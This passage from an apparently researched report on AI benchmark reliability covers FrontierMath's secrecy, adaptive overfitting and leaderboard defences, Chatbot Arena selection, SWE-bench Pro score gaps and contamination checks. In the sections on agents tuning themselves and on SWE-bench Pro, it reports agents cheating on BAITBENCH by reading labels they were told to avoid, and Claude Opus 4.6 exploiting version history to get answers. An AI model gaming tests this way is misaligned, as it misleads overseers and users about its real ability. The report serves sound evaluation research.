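Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, and would get only the problems for those 50. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

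The contract had also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

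In its reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that started the dispute, Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was verbal and, as Epoch described it, covered only training. A company can overfit without training on the problems, for instance by testing several versions of a model on the set and keeping the best.

Epoch responded to this with the hold-out, and later made a stricter one for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. OpenAI has 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch keeps another 20 problems and their solutions private. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports no evidence of overfitting by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which did better on the 20 than on the 28. This is reassuring about one model, but Epoch could run the check only because it had kept some problems back. Under the original plan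 for the 50 held-out problems, OpenAI would have had the questions. That would have given less protection, since a company with good mathematicians can work out the solutions itself.

### What secrecy costs

As the dispute shows, outsiders can't tell who has seen a private test. They have to trust the benchmark's operators, who may have signed contracts that limit what they can say. ARC Prize is much more open about its funding and rules, but no outsider can verify that a provider deleted the puzzles.

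Another drawback is that errors can go uncorrected for a long time. When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that in June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. For a year and a half, people had cited scores on a test with far more errors than its makers thought, and outsiders could have checked only the few published samples.

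Secrecy was probably not the only cause. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days, so few people would have checked them even if they had been public. Publication doesn't guarantee quick repairs either. GAIA's released questions had been public for more than two years when anivenu's audit judged 16.4% of them defective. But one volunteer could do that audit without permission, and nobody outside can audit GAIA's withheld questions. If they were equally flawed, about 49 of the 300 would be defective, yet the top entry got only about 20 wrong. Perhaps the withheld questions are cleaner, or perhaps the agent gave the expected answers to flawed questions, but only people with the answers can check.

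ARC Prize bases each verified score on a single run, and outsiders also can't rerun the semi-private tasks to see how much the score varies. To limit exposure of the tasks, ARC Prize rarely verifies systems that send data to providers it does not trust, and it requires commercial providers to have revenue of more than $10 million a month. It set the revenue requirement because it thinks large commercial providers are under more pressure to build models that work beyond the benchmark. A small developer with an excellent agent could therefore be unable to get a verified score.

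Openness also helps catch leaks. SWE-bench publishes the logs of leaderboard entries. CAISI points out that this allowed outsiders to measure how much the version-history loophole had affected the rankings. If the logs had been private, the operators would have had to do that work.

### Ways to allow outside checks

A trusted third party can avoid some of these problems by inspecting material the public can't see. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics that reviews its testing policy, scoring and data security. The panel can vouch for the procedure but not for a particular score, because it does not review every result. An auditor with access to the tasks, the answers and a sample of logs could check more. For FrontierMath, such an auditor would also have needed to see the contract with OpenAI.

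Operators can also publish part of the material. CAISI suggests releasing logs for a representative subset of tasks while holding out the rest. Epoch has made 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems public. Twelve problems are enough to show outsiders what the problems look like, but too few to estimate an error rate. If a third of all the problems were faulty, a random sample of 12 could easily contain from one to seven faulty ones.

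Delayed release offers a fuller check. The operators keep a set private while it is in use, then publish the tasks, answers and logs when a new set replaces it. Outsiders can then find errors and correct the old scores, although companies may already have made decisions based on those scores. The approach also needs a steady supply of new tasks. CORE-Bench's developers prepared for this by keeping a second test set in reserve, which they opened after agents passed 80% on the first.

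Some tasks can be made public because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof, so anyone can check a published proof.

This protection weakens as people and AI systems solve the problems. Epoch AI's results page lists 17 solved since the benchmark's launch. According to the page, as of late October every solution was more recent than the training data of any model tested. Future models will have those 17 proofs in their training data, and an agent with web access can look them up today. The method also requires a way to check an answer without already knowing it. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but no comparable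 program can confirm that an agent found the right clinical trial or handled a customer's complaint properly.

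## Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

Developers can overfit to a hidden test set without seeing any of its tasks or answers, because they see their scores. Suppose a developer submits two versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores higher. The higher-scoring version may be a better agent, or it may have been lucky on these particular tasks. Either way, the developer builds the next version on it, and any luck stays in the published score. Adaptive overfitting means gains that come from using a test's past scores to decide what to submit or publish.

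Precise scores can reveal individual answers. GAIA's leaderboard reports scores to two decimal places, and its top score of 93.36% corresponds to 281 right answers out of 301. If a developer could resubmit the same answers with one changed, they could tell from the new score whether the change had helped.

### The best of 20 submissions

Suppose a developer submits 20 agents to a test of 300 tasks. Each agent has a true success rate of 50%, and their marks are independent, so one agent's result on a task says nothing about another's. The standard error of each score is 2.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent's score will be too high by about

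$$1.87 \times 2.9 = 5.4 \text{ points}$$

The developer can publish a score of 55.4% without cheating, even if the grader marks every rollout correctly, but the agent would score about 50% on new tasks.

Real submissions are less independent than this, because they all face the same tasks and many are variants of one agent. If the test happens to have unusually easy tasks, all 20 scores go up, but this shared luck doesn't add to the inflation from choosing the highest score. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two agents' marks, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

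Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar 66 models were on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On average, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two models' results. Twenty equally similar agents would inflate the best score by 3.4 points, compared with 5.4 for twenty independent agents.

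Luck also affects agents' scores in a way that it mostly doesn't affect image classifiers' scores, because agents' results vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.0 point for one agent on 500 tasks, which would be about 1.3 points on 300 similar tasks. The best of 20 runs would then be about 2.4 points above the agent's average.

### When each score shapes the next submission

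In the best-of-20 example, the developer could have built all the agents before seeing any scores. The error can be larger when each score influences the next submission. For $k$ submissions fixed in advance and $n$ test examples, Mania and colleagues put the largest likely error on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. With adaptive submissions, it can be on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log k}$ by 1.7 but $\sqrt{k}$ by 10.

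*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that achieves this faster growth on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits $k$ random sets of answers, keeps the ones that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among those. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. On 300 questions, the best of 100 random submissions would be expected to score about 57%, and the majority vote about 63%. The majority vote would still get only 50% on new questions.

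Random guessing would not work on GAIA's open-ended questions, but a developer with two agents could submit random mixtures of their answers. Where the agents disagree and one is right, choosing between their answers is equivalent to answering a yes-or-no question.

This overfitting can happen without an attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst following a common routine on pure noise. The data consisted of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 most promising into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

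### The reusable hold-out and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program called Thresholdout, which controls what developers learn about the held-out data. Applied to a benchmark with public and hidden tasks, it would work as follows:

1. The operators set a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the program may reveal a hidden score.
2. For each submission, the program computes the score on the public tasks and the score on the hidden tasks.
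3. It adds random noise to the threshold. If the gap between the two scores is within the noisy threshold, it reports the public score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the hidden score with noise added and takes one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If an agent scores 60% on the public tasks and 58% on the hidden ones, the program will usually report 60%. If a revised agent scores 68% and 59%, the program will report a score close to 59%, from which the developer can tell that most of the public gain was overfitting.

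In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In theory, it can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them exceed the threshold. But the formal guarantee needs far more data than any agent benchmark has. With the constants in the proof, it would take about 5.5 million hidden tasks to guarantee with 95% probability that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for practical use, and they used looser settings in their own experiment.

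Thresholdout is also poorly suited to the hold-outs that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for general agents. If the hidden tasks come from new websites or domains, scores on them will probably be lower even without overfitting, and Thresholdout would use up its budget reporting that difference.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs no public tasks. It stores each team's best reported score and reports a new one, rounded, only if a submission beats the stored score by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the stored score. A developer learns very little from a failed experiment and can't build on tiny improvements. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, the error shrinks more slowly with the number of tasks $n$, as $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

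Choosing the margin is awkward, so they also give a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the task-by-task difference between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose a new version of an agent and the previous best get different marks on 60 of 300 tasks. The margin is then about $\sqrt{0.2/300}$, or 2.6 points, so the new version has to solve at least eight more tasks than the previous best before the developer sees a new score.

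Blum and Hardt tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from their simulated voting attack, which strongly biased Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder.

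Under the Ladder, the best of 20 submissions can still benefit from luck, because its reported score can be only about one margin below the highest actual score. Teams can also get around the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

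### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Under this theory, benchmarks that thousands of researchers have used for years should be badly overfitted. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

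The pattern across models suggests that the drop in accuracy was not due to overfitting. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the order of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning had mainly exploited the old test images, newer models would have kept gaining on the old set and stalled on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they matched the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest of the new images.

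Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because it usually splits its test data at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even with up to 35,000 submissions to one competition. Where the best submissions did overfit, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

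Part of the explanation may be that submissions resemble one another, as Mania and colleagues found for image models. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tried 30 random training configurations for each model and compared choosing the best one by test score with choosing it by score on separate data. Using the test score inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language test with only 2,767 examples in total.

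When every model was tuned on the test set, the same model came first on all five benchmarks. When only one model at a time had this advantage, 18 of 40 models moved up the ranking. A leaderboard with inflated scores can therefore still rank agents sensibly if everyone has had similar opportunities to tune, but this is unlikely when one company can afford far more submissions than another.

### Agent tests with a few hundred tasks

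None of these studies covers agent benchmarks, which are much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The table assumes several submissions that each have a true success rate of 50%, and shows how many percentage points above 50% the highest score is expected to be.

| Submissions | 300 tasks, independent marks | 300 tasks, correlation of 0.6 | 10,000 tasks, independent marks |
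|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

A selection effect that is negligible on a large Kaggle competition could therefore decide the order of the top agents on a small benchmark. In Roelofs and colleagues' study, five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Three of these had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples, another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, and the fifth had a non-random split. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, because small sets also produce large gaps by chance. But most agent benchmarks resemble these exceptions in having few tasks and often few sources.

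A run through 300 tasks costs about $550 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, so agent developers are unlikely to make 35,000 submissions. But an AI company can easily afford twenty runs, which would cost about $11,000.

Agents that do the tuning themselves can overfit too. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents received small machine-learning problems and instructions to raise a public test score. In one problem the labels were coin flips, so any reliable score above 50% had to come from fitting those particular labels. The agents could see the public labels but were instructed to use them only through the scoring program. Model judges classified 16.3% of the results on this problem as cheating, and accuracy in those cases was typically 25 points lower on a hidden set. Some agents read the labels directly, so not all of this overfitting came from leakage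 through scores.

The ImageNet and Kaggle results are good evidence that a large lead on an agent benchmark is not due to adaptive overfitting. They are little evidence of this for a 3-point lead on 300 tasks when nobody knows how many versions each developer tried.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chat models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

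*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

To measure the effect, they secretly submitted the same Cohere model twice. The two copies were rated 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Part of that gap could reflect a real difference in quality, which would not inflate the chosen version's rating.

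The operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of this. They said that every provider could test several versions before release, and that LMArena published only the released model's score. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. For companies that had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena promised to label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

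The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to interpret because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators replied that the simulation only drew random numbers with an assumed spread. In their own simulation, the differences between 50 identical submissions were negligible.

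How much the best rating is inflated depends on how many votes each version gets. If the margins of error in Singh and colleagues' experiment are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the highest rating among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average. With 100 times as many votes for each model, it would be about 2 points too high.

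Collecting new votes after release is the right remedy, because the company chose its version before anyone cast those votes. But if the rating combines equal numbers of old and new votes, the inflation would only fall by half. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the first reply, about publishing only the released model's score, missed the main problem, because companies could still submit dozens of models and pick the winner, and the public would never learn how the others had done.

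Operators of a fixed agent benchmark have to limit the effect of luck in advance or withhold some tasks, because no new votes come in to reduce the advantage of a submission that was chosen because it scored well by chance.

### Rules for running a leaderboard

Caps on submissions should be low and apply to organisations, since one developer can open several accounts. On 300 tasks with a cap of five, a developer who submits equally good agents and reports the best score can expect to inflate it by at most about 3.4 points. Raising the cap from 20 to 100 adds only 1.8 points to this inflation, but it gives developers many more chances to adjust their agents in response to earlier scores. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable, but most of the competitions they studied had test sets large enough for reuse to do little harm.

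Operators should also publish every score, or at least the number of submissions behind each published one, so that readers can discount a 3-point lead that came from the best of 20 attempts. Singh and colleagues recommend barring companies from withdrawing scores, and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time.

Rounding scores helps but is not enough by itself. Blum and Hardt's voting attack still works on scores with errors of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.8 percentage points on 300 tasks. It is safer to also apply the Ladder's rule and show a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by about one standard error. Developers lose some useful feedback this way, so they need public tasks for everyday debugging.

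The strongest protection is a final hold-out set that the operators use only once. Each team nominates one agent before seeing any results from that set, as in a Kaggle competition. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect Higgs bosons in physics data in which one team had tuned its settings semi-automatically to the public leaderboard. That team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

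With 600 hidden tasks, the operators could use 200 for feedback and 400 for the final evaluation. A final score near 50% would then have a margin of error of 4.9 points, compared with 4.0 if they used all 600. After publishing the results, they should treat the final set as used. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and moving the old one to development work after each round.

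Even then, the winner's score will be too high on average. If 20 equally good teams entered independent agents, the best score on a 300-task final would be inflated by the same 5.4 points, because picking the highest score also selects for luck. To measure the winning agent accurately, operators need to run it again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

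## Checking whether a public score is inflated

A public score is inflated if the agent would do worse on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Contamination and overfitting inflate scores. Developers and outside researchers can check for inflation in five main ways.

| Check | Who can do it | Result that suggests inflation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare public and private tasks | Whoever holds the private tasks | Lower score on the private tasks | The private tasks may be harder |
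| Rebuild the test from scratch | Anyone who can afford to write tasks | Lower score on the new tasks | The new tasks may be harder |
| Compare tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff | Anyone, if the tasks have dates | Lower score on the later tasks | Difficulty may change over time |
| Search the training data for test material | The model's developer | Matching text | Misses reworded copies |
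| Ask the model to reproduce a reference solution | Anyone with access to the model | Details that the task doesn't give away | A model may have seen a solution without being able to recite it |

Comparing a model's scores on two sets of tasks gives an estimate of the inflation in percentage points, but the cause remains uncertain. Finding test material in the training data or the model's output identifies a cause without showing how much it raised the score.

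### SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial tasks

Scale AI reports separate SWE-bench Pro scores for its 731 public tasks and for the 276 commercial tasks built from code it bought from startups. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.227 \times 0.773}{731} + \frac{0.178 \times 0.822}{276}} = 0.028$$

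The gap of 4.9 points is therefore 1.8 standard errors. An agent equally good at both kinds of task would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

The latest like-for-like pairs cover four models that Scale ran on both sets with the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The public scores come from Scale's public leaderboard. The commercial scores come from Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page (2026). Morph, which sells access to AI models, copied them from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. The 2025 rows use the scores Deng and colleagues reported.

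| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Same, allowing for repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
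| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The last column corrects for the correlation between tasks from the same repository, which Qiu estimated at 0.034 for SWE-bench Verified. At that correlation, the 731 public tasks from 11 repositories give about as much information as 227 independent tasks, and the 276 commercial tasks from 18 repositories give about as much as 186. The correction may be too small, because on some public repositories every model that Deng and colleagues tested solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half.

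GPT-5.4's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The gaps for Meta's two Muse Spark models are borderline after the correction, and Claude Opus 4.6's could easily be due to chance.

Comparing scores from runs with different settings can make the gap look much larger. In the 2025 tests, which allowed 50 turns, GPT-5 at medium reasoning solved 23.3% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, a gap of 8.4 points. Morph's table gives the same commercial score but pairs it with a public score of 41.8% from a run with high reasoning, up to 250 turns and no cost limit, which makes the gap almost 27 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same mistake increases the gap from 8.5 points to 33.6.

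None of the strongest current models has a pair of scores like this. In September 2026 Scale released a second version of the public set, with 642 checked tasks. Scale Labs reports that the best agents already solve about 99% of it, and its list of leaderboards includes no commercial counterpart to the new set.

### Harder code or leaked answers?

A gap of 4.5 standard errors rules out luck in the draw of tasks, but the two sets could still differ in difficulty. In its announcement of the benchmark, Scale describes the commercial set as harder and also treats the lower scores as a better measure of how models handle unseen code. The startups' code could be harder for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as poor documentation or an unusual mix of programming languages.

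Faulty tasks could also produce a gap. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Some of their tests rejected correct repairs, which lowers scores, and others accepted incomplete ones, which raises them. Outsiders can't check whether the commercial tasks have the same faults in the same proportions.

An agent can also find answers in its environment, even if its training data were clean. According to a March 2026 bug report about mini-SWE-agent, described by Morph, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the repository's version history on 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which version of mini-SWE-agent produced its scores. The loophole would widen the gap between public and commercial scores only if it helped more on the public tasks.

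Scale tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as it released the benchmark in 2025, so neither model could have trained on the published task files, though both could have trained on the open-source code behind them. The gap already existed then. If later models had learned the published tasks, it should have grown.

Because the success rates differ so much, the gaps are better compared using odds (the number of tasks solved for each one failed) than percentage points. GPT-5's odds were 1.9 times as high on the public tasks as on the commercial ones, and so were GPT-5.4's about a year later. For Claude, the ratio fell from 1.4 with Opus 4.1 to 1.2 with Opus 4.6. These ratios are imprecise, and GPT's could have risen by more than half without the rise being distinguishable from chance. Still, the simplest reading is that most of the gap was there from the start, either because the commercial tasks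 are harder or because the models already knew the open-source code.

### Designs that would separate the two

The cleanest design is to write all the tasks first and then choose at random which ones to publish. The published and unpublished tasks will then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a score gap that appears later is good evidence of exposure or overfitting. When scores are near 50%, detecting a 5-point gap with 80% probability takes about 1,570 independent tasks in each group.

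With open-source code, operators can randomly split the tasks within each repository into public and held-out groups. This balances difficulty well, but it detects only knowledge of the particular tasks, because a model that has learned the repository benefits equally on both groups. With purchased code, publishing one task means publishing the code around it, so each repository has to be entirely public or entirely held out. Scale would have had 18 repositories to divide, and a few difficult ones in the same group could produce a gap of several points.

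If random assignment is impossible, operators can match the public and private tasks by language, number of files and lines changed, and the time a programmer needs. Matching controls only for the features they measure, so they can also run older models on both sets as a baseline. If models that can't have seen either set score 5 points lower on the private tasks, those tasks are probably harder. If a new model scores 12 points lower, only the remaining 7 points need another explanation.

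Scale already has most of what this comparison requires. Deng and colleagues describe the 858 held-out tasks as mirroring the public set. If the tasks were independent, comparing the two sets would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points. But Scale says it won't publish the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

### Rebuilt tests and later tasks

GSM1k is the best-known benchmark rebuilt to check for contamination. In 2024, Scale AI wrote new problems to mirror GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, and matched the two sets on measures such as human success rates and the number of steps in a solution. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Those models are long out of date and were answering short questions, so the result is only of historical interest, but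 the careful matching is still worth copying.

Newer tests for agents have not matched their tasks to an older set in this way. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new source code that behaves identically. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* contains 50 tasks built on the same idea. But Vetto changed how it designed the tasks and their tests, so a difference between the two benchmarks' scores could come from the new design. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

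Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from private code licensed from companies. The best of eight agents, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. This is useful evidence of how hard such work is for agents, but the benchmark has no matching public set, so it can't show whether any public score is inflated.

Operators can check more cheaply by comparing a model's score on bugs fixed before its training data ended with its score on bugs fixed afterwards. The model can't have memorised the later fixes. Two problems are common with this comparison. The stated cutoff may apply only to the main stage of training, with newer material added later. The newer bugs may also be harder, as repositories grow and maintainers clear the easy ones. Testing an older model, whose cutoff falls before both groups, helps show whether the newer bugs are harder. An agent with web access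 can still look up a recent fix, so the test has to run offline.

### Searching the training data

An overlap search looks for sequences of $n$ words or tokens, called n-grams, that occur in both the benchmark and the training data. Short sequences produce false alarms. An 8-token search in *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, flagged three items in a set of 500 maths problems, all because of stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Longer sequences avoid this, but changing one word in the middle is enough to break a match.

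*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its latest open models, shows why coding benchmarks need such checks. Before fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained the larger model on 65.4 billion tokens of mostly software-engineering data. GitHub issues paired with the code that resolved them made up 41% of this data, and SWE-bench tasks have almost the same form. NVIDIA says it decontaminated every source against SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

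The report also compares the model with and without the extra training, after identical fine-tuning, which gives some evidence of whether this worked. With the usual scaffold, the extra training changed the score on SWE-bench Verified from 71.3% to 71.9%, and on SWE-bench Pro from 52.1% to 51.7%. If the extra data had taught the model the benchmarks' fixes, both scores should have risen. The comparison can't detect fixes that the model had already learned in earlier training.

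*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives more detail about a further training run on the same model:

| Benchmark | Items sharing a 13-word sequence with the training text | Largest share of one item's 8-word sequences found there |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0 | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 0 | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0 | 6.6% |

The paper adds that none of the run's software-engineering tasks shared a repository with the benchmarks, and that Terminal-Bench's canary string appeared in no training prompt. This is good evidence that the run didn't train the model on direct copies of benchmark tasks. But the search covered only that run's training text, and the model had already been trained on trillions of tokens before the run.

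Some developers search much more widely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, scanned all the models' training data against 208 benchmarks and removed matching documents for the 18 on which it reports results. The highest match rate in any source was 0.026% of documents. The share of benchmark tasks with a match would be more useful for judging a score, because a tiny share of documents can still cover every task. In a source with 100 million documents, 0.026% would be 26,000, many times the number of tasks in most agent benchmarks.

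Even a thorough search can miss the material that matters most for agents. People rewrote the task descriptions for SWE-bench Pro, so the original GitHub issue could be in the training data without sharing many long sequences with the benchmark. The training data may also contain a task's solution without its description. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a training method for command-line agents, found no overlap between its own training tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it compared only task descriptions. For coding benchmarks, excluding whole repositories is safer. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports checking that the company's training tasks shared no repositories with SWE-bench Pro. Like the *Tmax* check, this covers only the company's own training tasks, not what any underlying model learned earlier.

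A developer can measure how many points an overlap adds to a score by leaking some tasks into the training data on purpose. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) does this with two question sets. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on data that includes benchmark questions one, three or five times, and another copy on the same amount of data without them. The difference between their scores measures the effect of the leak. Doing this with long coding tasks would cost more, but any company that trains its own models could do it.

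### Asking for the reference solution

To check whether a model has seen a task's solution, a tester can give it the task's name or description, without the repository, and ask for the fix. An exact match on something arbitrary, such as an unusual variable name or a comment, is strong evidence that it has. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported in February 2026 that models could recall fixes from that benchmark, and that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed. Testers should also ask for solutions to private or very recent tasks, to learn how often a model produces a close match by guessing.

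A failure to recite is much weaker evidence. A different prompt might have worked, and partial memory, such as knowing which file to change, can help an agent that couldn't write out the fix. Exposure doesn't prove that a score is inflated either. Vetto points out that a model may have read the source code of a ProgramBench program in training and still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

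Broken tasks offer another way to test whether an agent remembers a benchmark's solutions. Using an automated review checked by people, OpenAI judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken. The best pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or about 144 failures, so that agent must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. About 30 of the 200 had tests that were too lenient, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with misleading or incomplete instructions or overly strict tests. The agent may have remembered the original fixes, or it may have guessed well from the surrounding code. Reading the rollouts from those passes would be an easy way to find out.

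Submitted results can also contain direct traces. According to Morph, someone asked Scale in September 2026 not to publish their pending score of 570 out of 731, saying that 371 of the results contained traces matching later versions of the public code or its tests.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be most useful with a baseline from older models, because the tasks left after cleaning may be easier or harder than those removed.

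### Do private tasks change the ranking?

Model rankings on SWE-bench Pro appear to depend on whether the tasks are public or commercial, but the evidence comes mainly from one model. Among the four recent models, GPT-5.4 falls from second on the public tasks to last on the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. GPT-5.4 leads Opus by 7.2 points on the public set and trails it by 3.7 on the commercial set, a swing of 10.9 points.

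That swing is 2.2 standard errors if the two models' marks are independent, and 3.1 if their marks on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5. It is also the largest swing among six possible pairs of models. Allowing for that, the probability of a swing this large by chance is at most about 17% with independent marks and about 1% with correlated marks. Differences between repositories would raise both probabilities. The commercial tasks alone don't show which model is better, because Opus's lead there is about one standard error.

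The 2025 results are even weaker. GPT-5 at high reasoning scored 3.2 points above Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks and 2.1 points below it on the commercial tasks. That 5.3-point change is between 1.4 and 1.9 standard errors under the same two assumptions. Recht and colleagues had far more test examples for ImageNet, and they found that new images lowered every model's score but hardly changed the ranking.

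There is therefore strong evidence that these agents score lower on SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks, moderate evidence that their ranking changes, and weak evidence that contamination is the reason. A model could also move down because it is worse at the languages or frameworks that startups use. Whatever the cause of the gap, a company choosing an agent for its own private code should give the commercial scores more weight, because those tasks are more similar to its own work. But with only 276 tasks, it shouldn't pay extra for a lead of 3 or 4 points.

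## Grading short answers by exact match

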